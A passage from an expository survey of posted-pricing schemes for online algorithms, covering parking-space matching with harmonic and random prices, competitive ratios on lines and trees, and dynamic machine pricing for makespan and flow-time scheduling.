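On a line, prices cannot reproduce Harmonic even with two servers. If the servers are at 0 and 1 and a request arrives at 2, Harmonic sends the server from 0 with probability 1/3, because it is twice as far away as the other. A customer at 2 strictly prefers that server only if P(0) + 2 < P(1) + 1. But at those prices a customer at 1 would also call the server from 0, whereas Harmonic would use the server already at 1. The same conflict arises whenever one server lies on a shortest route from another server to a possible request. The parking version of Harmonic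 avoids it by considering only the nearest free space on each side of the driver.

Other random prices could be worth looking for. Huang cites an OpenAI paper from September 2026 that gives a randomised algorithm with a ratio of order (log k)² in every metric space, against an adversary who fixes the requests in advance. Bubeck and colleagues showed that in some spaces no algorithm can achieve a ratio of lower order. The prices for lines and trees already achieve a ratio of k, the best possible for deterministic prices, so for large k only random prices could come close to the new algorithm's ratio.

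## Pricing parking spaces: online metric matching

Online metric matching is the problem of handing out places that can each be used only once, such as parking spaces. In the k-server problem, by contrast, a server can answer any number of requests, so later moves can make up for an early mistake. In the version of online metric matching that Cohen and colleagues study, a town has some free parking spaces, and cars arrive one at a time, with no more cars than spaces. Each driver takes a free space and stays until everyone has parked. As before, the designer wants to keep the total walking distance small, and each driver minimises her own walk plus the price.

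Most papers call the spaces servers and the cars requests, because the same model describes ride-hailing, where each customer takes up one of the available drivers. The distance need not be physical. In *Matching on the line admits no o(√log n)-competitive algorithm*, Peserico and Scquizzato (2020) give the example of a ski rental shop that wants to give each customer a pair that suits her height.

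### What free parking can cost

Suppose ten empty spaces lie along a road at −1, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511 metres. The first driver is heading for 0, and each later driver is heading for the space the previous driver took. Parking is free, and indifferent drivers go right.

| Driver | Heading for | Nearest free spaces | Takes | Walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
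| 2 | 1 | −1 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 and 7 | 7 | 4 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 255 | −1 and 511 | 511 | 256 |
| 10 | 511 | −1 | −1 | 512 |

Together they walk 1,023 metres. If the first driver had gone left, everyone else would have found a space exactly where she wanted it, and the total would have been 1 metre. The example does not depend on ties, since moving the leftmost space one centimetre further left makes every driver but the last strictly prefer to go right.

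With n cars the ratio is 2ⁿ − 1, so the price of anarchy of free parking grows exponentially with n. But the road must lengthen just as fast, to 524 kilometres for twenty cars, so the example is realistic for a street with ten free spaces but not for one with a hundred.

*Efficient Parking Allocation as Online Bipartite Matching with Posted Prices* (Meir, Chen and Feldman, 2013) counts the drivers who find an acceptable space instead of measuring distance. Each driver accepts any space within a certain distance and values all such spaces equally. With free parking, at least half as many drivers find an acceptable space as in the best allocation. If a driver who would park in the best allocation finds no acceptable space, someone else has taken the space she would have had, so each driver who parks can account for at most one such driver.

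Prices can still help in that setting. If everyone is heading for the same office, Meir and colleagues make each space slightly cheaper than the next one closer to the office. Each driver then takes the furthest space she will accept and leaves the closer ones for people who will not walk as far. This allocation is optimal for every order of arrival.

### When free parking is good enough

Taking the nearest free option works well in many experiments, despite its bad worst-case ratio. In *The Power of Greedy for Online Minimum Cost Matching on the Line*, Balkanski, Faenza and Perivier (2022) try to explain this by studying random input. They compare the expected total distance under greedy behaviour with the expected offline optimum, so the ratio measures average performance rather than the worst case.

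If n spaces and n destinations are placed independently and uniformly at random along a road, this ratio stays below a constant that does not depend on n. The same holds if the number of spaces exceeds the number of cars by a fixed percentage. If an adversary places the spaces and only the destinations are random, the ratio can grow like log n. Balkanski and colleagues show this with a road on which the spaces are almost uniformly spread. Many spaces lie together at one end, the next stretch has none, and the remaining spaces are spread evenly over the rest of the road.

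The favourable results depend on random destinations, because randomising only the order of arrival helps much less. When an adversary chooses all the locations and the cars then arrive in random order, greedy behaviour can still have a ratio of at least n^0.22, according to earlier work that Balkanski and colleagues cite.

Spare spaces also help. *The Value of Excess Supply in Spatial Matching Markets* (2021) studies random locations on a road of fixed length with slightly more spaces than cars, say 1 percent more. The expected total distance under greedy behaviour is then at most of order (log n)³, even if an adversary chooses the order of arrival. Without the spare spaces, the total is of order √n even when cars are assigned with full knowledge of future arrivals. A town may therefore gain more from adding a few spaces than from setting prices carefully.

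In two dimensions, greedy behaviour is slightly worse. Yang and Yu (2026) proved in *Optimal analysis of Greedy for stochastic online Euclidean matching* that its ratio for random points in a square grows like √(log n), whereas other online algorithms have a constant ratio. In three or more dimensions, the greedy ratio is again constant.

All these results concern a fixed stock of spaces that the cars gradually use up. Chen and Qian (2026), in *Greedy Spatial Matching Creates Supply Deserts*, study a market where each unit taken is replaced, so that m units, for instance idle taxis, are always available on a circle of length 1. Each customer arrives at a uniformly random point and takes the nearest unit, and a new unit then appears at another uniformly random point. Chen and Qian proved that the long-run average distance shrinks only like m to a power between −0.645 and −0.593, more slowly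 than the 1/m one might expect when customers and new units have the same distribution. At that rate, having a thousand times as many taxis divides the average distance to the customer by only about 60 to 90.

This happens because nothing restores the balance between neighbourhoods. Suppose customers in each half of the circle used only units from their own half. The number of units in a half would then rise and fall like a random walk, with no pull towards an even split, and in the long run every split between the halves would be equally likely. The same happens within each half, within each quarter and so on, so many small stretches end up almost empty.

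If a random fraction of customers must take the nearest unit in the clockwise direction, the average distance falls to within a polylogarithmic factor of 1/m. This fraction can shrink slowly towards zero as m grows, so, as Chen and Qian point out, almost all customers could still choose freely.

Posted prices cannot reproduce this intervention on a circle. As in the earlier example of parking on a ring, each unit would have to be cheaper on average than the one behind it all the way round, which is impossible. On a straight road, the designer could get a similar effect by occasionally posting prices that fall steadily in one direction, but the proof covers only the circle.

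For a fixed stock and a known distribution of destinations, prices can achieve a constant ratio in every finite metric space. Before each arrival, an algorithm called Fair-Bias finds the plan that spreads the distribution of destinations evenly over the free parking spaces with the least total distance. It then sends the driver where the plan sends people with her destination. *O(1)-Competitive Stochastic Online Metric Matching in General Metrics* (Fakcharoenphol, Manurangsi and Vajanopath, 2026) proves that Fair-Bias has a constant ratio in every finite metric space, with a proof that the AI model Gemini 4 Carbon first found. The constant is 9 on lines and trees. *Constant Competitive Ratios for Stochastic Online Metric Matching* (Fan and Kang, 2026) gives an explicit constant of 700 for any metric space when each destination is equally likely to be at any of the parking spaces.

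Fair-Bias passes the cycle test for prices because its plan minimizes total walking distance, so no group of drivers could walk less in total by exchanging spaces in a cycle. When the plan divides drivers with the same destination among several spaces, the resulting prices leave them indifferent between those spaces. Tiny random surcharges can then break the ties so that every free space remains equally likely to fill, as the proof of the ratio requires.

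On a road with random spaces and random destinations, prices can improve on free parking by at most a constant factor. Prices matter more when demand is unpredictable or concentrated, such as when a concert or a road closure sends one driver after another to the same few places.

### Harmonic pricing

For arbitrary destinations on a line, Cohen and colleagues use Gupta and Lewi's Harmonic algorithm for parking. A driver whose destination has a free space takes it. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses between the nearest free spaces on the left and right with probabilities inversely proportional to their distances from the destination.

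Consider a block of occupied spaces between two free ones, L on the left and R on the right, at distance d from each other. The designer draws the price difference P(L) − P(R) uniformly from the interval between −d and d. A driver inside the block who is a from L and b from R, with a + b = d, chooses L if

a + P(L) < b + P(R), or P(L) − P(R) < b − a.

The uniform draw falls below b − a with probability

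(b − a + d) / 2d = 2b / 2d = b/d,

which is exactly Harmonic's probability of sending her left. The designer does not need to know a or b, because the same draw gives the right probability for every destination in the block.

As with servers on a line, price differences this small give no driver a reason to walk past a free space, so the designer can treat each block separately and add up the differences. Suppose the free spaces are at 0, 10 and 16, with occupied spaces in between. The designer draws one number between −10 and 10 and another between −6 and 6. If the draws are 3 and −2, the prices could be 3, 0 and 2. The designer draws again before the next car arrives. The scheme depends only on which spaces are free, so sensors in the road are enough to run it.

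In the example with ten cars, each driver who finds her destination full is equally far from the two nearest free spaces. She goes left with probability 1/2, and if she does, every later driver finds a space at her own destination. The k-th driver walks 2ᵏ⁻¹ metres if all her predecessors went right, which happens with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so each driver adds 1 metre to the expected total. The expected total for the ten drivers is therefore 10 metres instead of 1,023.

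Let Δ be the largest distance between two spaces divided by the smallest. Gupta and Lewi proved that Harmonic has a competitive ratio of order log Δ, and harmonic prices have the same price of anarchy.

Comparing two histories that differ in a single driver's choice shows where the logarithm comes from. After that choice, each history has one free space that the other lacks. If these two spaces are δ apart, the probability that later arrivals ever widen the gap to k is at most δ/k, just as a player who starts a fair game with δ dollars has at most a δ/k chance of reaching k dollars. In the ten-car example, the gap doubles or disappears with equal probability each time. Each doubling of the distance adds about δ to the expected size of the largest gap, and there are about log Δ doublings between the shortest distance and the longest.

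Cohen and colleagues also give a bound of order n² that does not depend on Δ. There are at most n² different distances between spaces, and each can add at most δ.

### The two drivers again

In the earlier example, the free spaces are at 0 and 10. Driver 1 is heading for 4, and driver 2 for either 0 or 10. With harmonic prices, driver 1 now takes space 0 with probability 0.6.

| Driver 2 heading for | Total if driver 1 takes space 0 | Total if she takes space 10 | Expected total | Optimum | Ratio |
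|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | 10.8 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 8.8 | 4 | 2.2 |

The worse ratio is 2.2, compared with 7/3 for free parking and 4 for a fixed surcharge of 3 on space 0.

In the worst case over destinations, harmonic prices are no better than free parking on this street. Suppose driver 1 is heading for a point 0.1 from space 0, so she goes to space 10 with probability 1 percent. If driver 2 wants space 10, the total distance is 19.9 when driver 1 has taken that space and 0.1 otherwise. The expected total is almost 0.3, nearly three times the optimum. As driver 1's destination approaches space 0, the ratio approaches 3, which is also the price of anarchy of free parking. Harmonic prices do better only when more cars follow and early mistakes can grow.

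When there are only two spaces, other random prices do better. Cohen and colleagues proved that prices can reproduce any algorithm on a line that meets two conditions. A driver must get a space at her destination if one is free there, and within a block, moving her destination closer to a space must not reduce her chance of getting it. The designer could therefore make the probability of each space inversely proportional to the square of its distance from her destination. Driver 1 would take space 0 with probability 36/52, and both ratios in the table would be about 1.92. The worst ratio over all destinations would be 2, when she is heading for the midpoint. No scheme can guarantee a lower ratio on this street, because a driver heading for the midpoint takes one of the two spaces with probability at least 1/2, and driver 2 may want that one.

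### Which algorithms have prices on a tree

Bender and colleagues proved that prices can reproduce a matching algorithm on a tree if and only if the algorithm is monotone, meaning that moving a driver's destination towards a space never lowers her probability of getting that space.

Prices always lead to monotone behaviour, for the same reason as in the k-server problem. When the prices are random, this holds for every draw, so the probabilities are monotone too.

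The converse is harder for randomized algorithms. A deterministic algorithm divides the tree into regions, each served by one free space, and the designer can price the spaces as in the k-server problem. For a randomized algorithm, the designer needs a probability distribution over such divisions that assigns each space to each destination with the same probability as the algorithm does.

Bender and colleagues build the distribution by adding one dead end at a time. Suppose they attach a new dead end u to the tree at v. The algorithm gives a space i elsewhere in the tree to drivers heading for v with probability 0.5, and to drivers heading for u with probability 0.3. By monotonicity, the second probability cannot exceed the first, because the route from u to i passes through v. Whenever v is in the region that i serves, u joins that region with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Otherwise u forms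 its own region, served by a free space at u. Drivers heading for u then get space i with probability 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3, as required.

The theorem reduces the pricing problem to finding a good monotone algorithm, which has proved difficult. Bender and colleagues found one for a special case, online metric searching, the problem discussed earlier in which states close permanently. Here the states are parking spaces, and a single car must move whenever its space closes. The best plan is to drive straight to the space that stays open longest. In matching terms, each closure is a driver arriving at the space that closes, and only one driver has to walk in the optimal solution. The ten-car sequence is an example.

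The algorithm keeps a weight for each leaf of the tree and reduces it when spaces on the path to that leaf close. The car moves at random so that its position is always distributed according to the weights. To handle different distances, the algorithm uses a variant of a hierarchically separated tree that keeps the roads between clusters.

The resulting ratio is of order (log Δ)⁶ · (log n)². With 100 spaces and Δ = 1,000, this expression is about 43 million using base-2 logarithms, while a deterministic central algorithm guarantees a ratio of 199 for any 100 spaces. The result shows that the ratio under posted prices can grow slowly with n and Δ, but it gives a town no useful guarantee.

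Bender, Gilbert and Pruhs later found prices for full matching on a spider, a tree made of several lines that meet at one point, also with a polylogarithmic competitive ratio. Arndt and colleagues see making the guess-and-double technique monotone as a major obstacle for other trees, so they studied the technique on a line.

### Reaching log n on a line

If a line has n equally spaced spaces, Δ is n − 1, and harmonic prices already have a ratio of order log n. With uneven spacing, Δ can be far larger. Gupta and Lewi solved this by adjusting the algorithm's distances based on an estimate Z of the optimal total distance. The algorithm never crosses a gap of length Z or more, since an optimal matching need not cross one, and it treats very short gaps as if they were about Z/n² long. The remaining distances differ by at most a factor that is a power of n, so the ratio is of order log n. Cohen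 and colleagues showed that prices can reproduce this algorithm if the designer has a rough estimate of the optimum in advance.

When no estimate of the optimal cost is given, Gupta and Lewi's Doubled Harmonic algorithm maintains its own estimate, Z. When the optimal cost of the requests so far reaches Z, the algorithm replaces Z with a higher power of ten. It then reruns itself on all past requests with the new estimate to find which spaces would now be free. For each new driver, it picks one of these spaces using harmonic odds, then sends her to the actually free space that a fixed pairing matches to it.

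Arndt and colleagues give an example that prices cannot reproduce. The parking spaces are at 0, 4, 11 and 31. Two drivers heading for 4 arrive, and the first takes the space at 4 and the second takes the one at 0. The estimate is now 10.

- If driver 3 is heading for 0, the optimal total for all three is 7. The estimate stays at 10 and she goes to space 11.
- If driver 3 is heading for 4, the optimal total is 11, which triggers a new estimate of 100. In the rerun, driver 2 may take space 11 instead of space 0. The imaginary free spaces are then 0 and 31, and driver 3 may end up at space 31.

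Moving the driver's destination closer to space 11 has made her less likely to get it. Whatever the prices, a driver who prefers space 11 to space 31 when heading for 0 would also prefer it when heading for 4.

In Modified Doubled Harmonic, Arndt and colleagues change two things. The first concerns requests that trigger a new estimate. A triggering driver between two free spaces gets the same odds as someone heading for the nearest point on one side of her that would not trigger, or for the free space itself if there is no such point before it. The algorithm chooses between the two sides as follows:

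- If someone at the point on the right would probably go left, it uses that point. The triggering driver is closer to the left-hand space, so her expected walk is no longer than that person's would be.
- Otherwise, if someone at the point on the left would probably go right, it uses that point, for the mirror-image reason.
- In the remaining case, it uses the left-hand point if her destination is in the left half of the interval and the right-hand point if it is in the right half.

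Her probability of going right therefore lies between the probabilities at the nearest non-triggering points, which keeps the algorithm monotone. Her expected walk is at most twice the largest of three distances: the distance to her nearest free space and the expected walks from those two points. The algorithm raises its estimate only after she has parked.

The modified algorithm also changes how drivers get from an imaginary space to a real one. Under Doubled Harmonic's fixed pairing, a driver may pass several free spaces. The modified algorithm keeps her direction but lets her stop at the first real free space. Between two neighbouring free spaces, the pairing divides the road into up to three stretches. Everyone goes left in the leftmost stretch, the harmonic odds apply in the middle one, and everyone goes right in the rightmost. The probability of going right never falls as the driver's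 starting point moves from left to right, so prices can reproduce the rule.

Stopping early preserves the guarantee. If a driver walks further than the distance to her imaginary space, the total distance between the imaginary and real free spaces falls by at least the excess. Each new estimate is at least ten times the previous one, so the distances walked under the earlier estimates total at most a constant multiple of the last. The final ratio is at most 150 times a quantity of order log n. In the example, driver 3 now goes to space 11 from either destination, because no free space lies to her left.

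The analysis assumes that every driver's destination is the location of some parking space, free or occupied. Without this assumption, a ratio of β becomes at most 2β + 1. A more serious practical limitation is that the algorithm requires the destinations of all earlier drivers, both to compute the optimal cost so far and to rerun itself. Harmonic prices can be set without this information, and on an evenly spaced street their ratio is of the same order.

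### How well central algorithms do

A star-shaped network shows why randomness matters for matching. Suppose n roads of length 1 meet at a hub, with one free space at the end of each. The first driver is heading for the hub, and each later driver is heading for the space that the previous one took. Any deterministic algorithm produces a total distance of at least 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1. The optimum is 1, since the first driver could have taken the space that nobody else wants. In every metric space, some deterministic algorithm achieves a ratio of 2n − 1, so this bound is exact.

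An oblivious adversary cannot follow a random algorithm in this way. If drivers choose at random among equally near spaces, and the adversary requests all but one of the spaces in a random order, the expected total for 100 spaces is about 9.4 instead of 199. Setting tiny random prices before each arrival is enough to make drivers choose this way.

The table shows how the best known ratios grow. In November 2026, Fakcharoenphol and colleagues still listed the bounds for central algorithms on lines and in general metric spaces as current.

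| | Deterministic algorithm | Random algorithm | Lower bound for random algorithms | Known prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | log n | log n | √(log n) | log n |
| Tree | 2n − 1 (exact) | (log n)² | log n | a power of logarithms, on spiders only |
| General metric space | 2n − 1 (exact) | (log n)² | log n | none with a comparable guarantee |

Gor, Roy and Varadarajan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Online Metric Matching on Δ-ary HSTs*, call the gap between log n and (log n)² in general metric spaces a longstanding open problem. They narrow it for hierarchically separated trees in which each cluster has at most D parts. On these trees, their algorithm has a competitive ratio of order log D · log log D, and no algorithm can do better than order log D. Like other results based on such trees, this one does not directly yield prices.

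For spaces on a line, Peserico and Scquizzato proved a lower bound of √(log₂(n + 1))/12. This shows that no algorithm has a constant competitive ratio for all n, but the bound exceeds 1 only when there are more than 2¹⁴⁴ spaces. For realistic numbers of spaces, the older lower bounds of 9 for deterministic algorithms and about 4.59 for randomized ones are more informative. They come from the problem of a cow that looks for a gate in a long fence without knowing which way to walk.

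Arndt and colleagues report that prices cannot reproduce Robust Matching, the best deterministic algorithm on the line, so it does not help a price setter. Antoniadis, Fischer and Tönnis (2017) proved in *A Collection of Lower Bounds for Online Matching on the Line* that a deterministic rule has a ratio of at least order log n if it uses only information from around the driver's destination and treats left and right alike.

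## Pricing machines in scheduling

A parked car takes a space away from every later driver. A job that joins a machine's queue leaves the machine open to others but makes them wait longer. In the model of Feldman and colleagues, each of m machines runs its jobs in order of arrival, so later jobs cannot delay earlier ones. An arriving job's owner knows how long it would take on each machine and how long the current queues are, and she joins the machine with the lowest total of

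load + processing time + price,

where the load is the time the machine needs for the jobs already in its queue. The designer wants a small makespan, which is the time when the last job finishes. All jobs arrive at time zero, one after another, although the pricing scheme also works when they arrive over time.

### Four kinds of machines

How much prices can achieve depends on how a job's processing times on different machines are related.

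- On identical machines, a job takes equally long everywhere.
- On related machines, each machine has a speed s, and a job of size p takes p/s.
- On restricted machines, a job of size p takes time p on some machines and cannot run on the others.
- On unrelated machines, a job's processing times can be any list of numbers.

The table gives the best ratios up to constant factors, as Feldman and colleagues report them. Greedy behaviour again means all prices are zero.

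| Machines | Greedy | Static prices | Dynamic prices | Best online algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Related | log m | log m | constant | constant |
| Restricted | log m | log m | log m | log m |
| Unrelated | m | m | m | log m |

On identical machines, greedy behaviour gives a makespan at most twice the optimum. The owner of the job that finishes last joined the shortest queue, so every machine was busy until that job started. Its start time is therefore at most the average load. Both the average load and the job's own processing time are at most the optimal makespan. The best known ratio for a central algorithm is only slightly better, at about 1.92 (Li, Li and Wu, 2019, *Well-behaved Online Load Balancing Against Strategic Jobs*).

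On restricted machines, prices can't improve on greedy behaviour by more than a constant factor, because no online algorithm can. For deterministic algorithms, an adversary can force this bound with a knockout tournament. With eight machines, it first splits them into four pairs and sends one job of size 1 to each pair, which can run only on those two machines. It then pairs up the four machines that received a job and sends one job to each new pair. Finally, it sends one job to the two machines that received a job in the second round. One machine ends up with three jobs, while the optimum puts each job on the other machine of its pair, so no machine gets more than one. With m machines, the ratio is log₂ m.

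Dynamic prices make a real difference only on related machines.

### Saving the fast machine for large jobs

Without prices, owners of small jobs choose the fast machines that should be left for large jobs. In one instance of a three-machine example from Feldman and colleagues, the machines have speeds 0.5, 0.55 and 1.2, and jobs of size 0.55, 0.5 and 1.2 arrive in that order. Each job would take exactly 1 unit of time on a different machine, so the optimal makespan is 1. Without prices, all three owners choose the fastest machine, and the last job finishes at 1.875. In larger examples of this kind, the ratio of the resulting makespan to the optimum grows like log m, where m is the number of machines.

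Aspnes and colleagues designed a central algorithm, now called Slow-Fit, that avoids this problem. It keeps an estimate Λ of the optimal makespan. A job fits on a machine if it would finish there by time 2Λ, and Slow-Fit puts each job on the slowest machine where it fits.

If Λ is at least the optimal makespan L, every job fits somewhere. Suppose one did not. The fastest machine's load must then already exceed L, because any job takes at most L on it. Some machine must have a load of at most L, since otherwise the total work would exceed what the optimal schedule can process. Let f be the fastest such machine. All machines faster than f have received more work than the optimal schedule gives them, so the optimal schedule must run one of their jobs, b, on f or a slower machine. Then b takes at most L on f and would have finished there by 2L. Slow-Fit would therefore have put b on f or a slower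 machine, which is a contradiction.

When a job fits on no machine, the estimate Λ is too low and Slow-Fit doubles it. Each estimate adds at most 2Λ to the makespan. Because the estimates double, they add up to less than twice the last one, which is less than twice the optimum. The makespan is therefore at most 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 times the optimum.

### The price for two machines

Slow-Fit looks at the job's size before choosing a machine, but prices have to work for every size. With two machines, one price is enough. Let the speeds be s₁ < s₂ and the current loads ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. Leave the slow machine free and charge P for the fast one. The owner of a job of size p chooses the slow machine if

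ℓ₁ + p/s₁ ≤ ℓ₂ + p/s₂ + P.

The fast machine saves more time for a larger job, so some size divides the jobs that go to the slow machine from those that go to the fast one. Slow-Fit puts this division at the largest job that finishes on the slow machine by 2Λ, which has size s₁(2Λ − ℓ₁). An owner with a job of exactly this size must be indifferent, so

P = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ + (1 − s₁/s₂)(2Λ − ℓ₁).

This price doesn't depend on p, so the designer can post it in advance.

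If the speeds are 1 and 2, both machines are empty and Λ = 3, then P = (1 − ½) · 6 = 3.

| Job size | Total on the slow machine | Total on the fast machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | slow |
| 6 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | either |
| 8 | 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | fast |

The slow machine would finish a job of size 6 at time 6, which is 2Λ. If a job of size 4 arrives first and joins the slow machine, the price of the fast machine rises to 4 + ½ · 2 = 5. Then only jobs of size up to 2 prefer the slow machine, and these are again the jobs that would finish there by time 6.

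### From Slow-Fit to Flex-Fit

Three difficulties arise when the designer tries to extend this price to any number of machines.

- Slow-Fit may put a small job on one of two equally fast machines and a large job on the other. As explained earlier, prices cannot separate jobs by size when the speeds are equal.
- The designer cannot tell whether the next job will be too large for the current estimate.
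- An owner whose job only just fits on a slower machine may choose the faster one, because she is indifferent.

Feldman and colleagues changed the algorithm to deal with all three. When machines have equal speeds, their variant, Flex-Fit, uses only the least loaded machine of each speed, and the designer sets an infinite price on the others. A job that fits on any machine of a given speed also fits on the least loaded one, so this restriction never rules out a speed at which the job would fit.

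To handle ties, Flex-Fit uses two limits, 2Λ and (2 + ε)Λ, where ε is a small positive number. If a job can finish on some machine by 2Λ, the algorithm may assign it to the slowest such machine, or to any slower machine where it would finish by (2 + ε)Λ. The prices make an owner indifferent between a machine and the next faster one with a finite price when the job would finish on the slower machine at exactly (2 + ε)Λ. An owner whose job would finish there by 2Λ therefore strictly prefers the slower machine, and ties arise only where Flex-Fit accepts either choice.

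A job that exceeds the second limit on every machine strictly prefers the fastest machine at the prices already posted. Flex-Fit sends such a job there, so the designer does not have to anticipate it. Afterwards, the designer at least doubles the estimate and treats all machines as empty when checking the limits. If a job exceeds the first limit on every machine but meets the second on at least one, Flex-Fit can either start a new phase or keep the old estimate, depending on which machine the owner chooses.

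The designer computes the prices by going through the machines from slow to fast, skipping any machine if a slower one can take jobs at least as large. The two-machine formula, with 2Λ replaced by (2 + ε)Λ, then gives the price difference between consecutive remaining machines. The fastest speed always has a finite price, so that oversized jobs can still be scheduled. The formula uses the full queues for the loads that owners compare, but counts only jobs from the current phase in the load it subtracts from the limit.

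The next table applies these prices to the earlier example, with an estimate of 1 and a second limit of 2.05. Each list gives the machines in order of speed.

| Job size | Prices | Owner's totals | Machine she joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0, 0.19, 1.30 | 1.100, 1.186, 1.755 | speed 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1.19, 2.30 | 2.100, 2.095, 2.713 | speed 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0, 0.28, 1.80 | 3.500, 3.368, 2.804 | speed 1.2 |

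The makespan is 1.1 instead of 1.875. The first two jobs are swapped compared with the optimal assignment, but this increases the makespan only slightly because the two machines have almost equal speeds.

In general, ordinary jobs add at most (2 + ε)Λ to the makespan in each phase, and the job that starts the phase adds at most Λ. Adding up the phases as for Slow-Fit gives a constant ratio of at most 4(3 + ε), or slightly more than 12. Li and colleagues give 5.828 as the best known ratio for deterministic central algorithms and 2.438 as a lower bound.

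The designer has to learn each job's size before the next job arrives, because the size determines the loads and the estimate. By then the job's owner has already chosen a machine and paid, so she gains nothing by lying about the size.

### Why fixed prices do not help

In the introductory example, with machines of speeds 1 and ½, a static price of slightly more than ½ on the fast machine produced the optimal schedule for jobs of sizes ½ and 1. If both jobs are a hundred times larger, this price is too small to change either owner's choice. The owner of the first job compares about 50.5 on the fast machine with 100 on the slow one, and the owner of the second compares about 150.5 with 200, so both choose the fast machine. The makespan is 150, although 100 is possible.

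Feldman and colleagues prove that no static prices improve on greedy behaviour in the worst case. To the owner of an arriving job, a fixed price has the same effect as a queue already on the machine. Suppose three unrelated machines have prices 0, 3 and 5. The adversary first sends a job of length 5 that only the first machine can run, then one of length 2 that only the second can run. Load plus price is now 5 on every machine, so later owners behave as if there were no prices. The adversary then sends a sequence that is bad for greedy behaviour, with jobs so long that the first two hardly affect the optimum. Similar filler jobs work for the other kinds of machines.

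If the static prices are random, the adversary can make the jobs so long that even the highest price is negligible. This works whenever the job sequence that is bad for greedy behaviour does not depend on how owners break ties. Static prices are then no better than zero prices, up to a constant factor.

### Unrelated machines

When m unrelated machines are free, the makespan is at most m times the optimum. An owner can always choose the machine that runs her job fastest, so each job raises the makespan by at most its shortest processing time. These shortest times sum to at most the total work in the optimal schedule, which is at most m times the optimal makespan.

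Feldman and colleagues proved that no dynamic prices can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their proof, a machine's entry cost is its load plus its price. Before each job, the adversary compares the entry costs and sends one of two kinds of job.

- If two entry costs differ by more than 0.01, it sends a job that takes 0.01 on the cheaper of these machines, no time on the other, and cannot run anywhere else. The owner chooses the cheaper machine.
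- If all entry costs are within 0.01 of one another, it sends a job that takes 1 on machine 1 and 1.02 on every other machine. The owner chooses machine 1.

The optimum processes jobs of the first kind in zero time. After m jobs of the second kind, machine 1 has a load of at least m, while the optimum puts one of these jobs on each machine and finishes by time 1.02. With ten machines the ratio is almost 10, and replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers brings it arbitrarily close to m. Repeating the procedure makes any additive constant negligible. Keeping the entry costs unequal forever doesn't help the designer, because each job of the first kind then adds 0.01 to the total load while the optimum stays the same.

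The designer doesn't know the next job's processing times, and the owner's response to prices depends only on the differences between those times. Suppose one job needs 0 on machine 1 and 0.01 on machine 2, and another needs 1 and 1.01. Both owners save 0.01 by using machine 1, so prices that send the second job to machine 2 also send the first one there. A central algorithm can spread jobs like the second across the machines and still put the first on machine 1, where it takes no time. On related machines with different speeds, the difference would be enough to determine the job's size and therefore all its processing times.

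The central algorithm by Aspnes and colleagues that achieves order log m gives each machine a penalty that grows exponentially with its load and puts each job where the total penalty rises least. In effect, it charges for each unit of processing time at a rate that depends on the load, whereas a posted price is the same for short and long jobs.

The gap remains with random prices, even if the adversary has to write down all the jobs in advance. Before each job, the adversary can compute from the scheme's description how likely the entry costs are to be unequal or nearly equal, and it prepares for a case that has probability at least ½. If that case is unequal entry costs, there are at most m² ordered pairs of machines, so some particular pair differs in a particular direction with probability at least 1/(2m²). A job of the first kind aimed at this pair then adds a small but fixed amount to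 the expected total load. If the case is nearly equal entry costs, a job of the second kind goes to machine 1 with probability at least ½. After enough jobs, either the wasted work far exceeds the optimum, or machine 1's expected load is about m/2 times the optimum.

The gap means that at least one inequality in the earlier ordering of four ratios is strict. Deterministic truthful mechanisms that settle payments immediately have the same difficulty as posted prices, because they also offer each owner a fixed price for each machine, and no owner in the construction is indifferent.

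### The longest wait

When jobs arrive over time, the makespan may be a poor measure of service. If a machine receives jobs all day, the last one will finish in the evening even under a good schedule. *Minimizing Maximum Flow Time on Related Machines via Dynamic Posted Pricing* (Im, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) instead aims to minimise the longest flow time, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion. The machines are related and run their jobs in order of arrival. Each owner minimises her own job's flow time plus the price. Bansal and Cloostermans had shown that without prices the ratio is at least of order m.

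Im and colleagues first show that prices can reproduce exactly those algorithms that choose a machine as soon as a job arrives and are monotone, meaning that a larger job never goes to a slower machine than a smaller job would at the same moment. If the owner's total on each machine is plotted against the size of her job, each machine gives a straight line with slope 1/s, where s is the machine's speed. The owner picks the machine whose line is lowest at her job's size. As the size grows, the lowest line can only change to a flatter one, which belongs to a faster machine. Conversely, the designer can reproduce any monotone algorithm by setting prices so that the lines cross at the sizes where the algorithm changes machines.

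This requires all speeds to be different, so Im and colleagues slow each machine by a tiny random amount by delaying the start of its jobs. This also makes ties between machines occur with probability zero. Feldman and colleagues did not alter the machines and let the adversary break ties. According to Im and colleagues, handling those ties accounts for most of the work in Feldman and colleagues' paper.

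Bansal and Cloostermans's algorithm Double-Fit already had a constant ratio, but it collected jobs into batches and assigned the largest first. Prices cannot reproduce this, because each job's owner chooses a machine as soon as she arrives. Im and colleagues showed that the batches are unnecessary. Suppose first that the designer knows the lowest possible maximum flow time, F. For each job, their algorithm, Immediate-Double-Fit, considers only the machines that could process it within time F.

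- If some of these machines have a load below 2F, it picks the slowest of them.
- Otherwise, it picks the slowest one with a load below 4F.

A job then waits for less than 4F and runs for at most F, so the ratio is at most 5. The hard part is proving that a suitable machine always exists.

The proof shows that, on any machine and all faster ones combined, the algorithm's unfinished work exceeds that of the optimal schedule by at most 3F times the machines' total speed. The lower limit of 2F keeps this true as time passes. If a machine's load exceeds 3F, its last job must have arrived when every faster machine already had a load of at least 2F. All these machines are therefore still busy, so the optimal schedule cannot process work on them any faster.

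If F is unknown, the algorithm starts with an estimate and multiplies it by 5/2 whenever a job fits nowhere. This gives a ratio of 25/2, slightly better than the 27/2 of Double-Fit.

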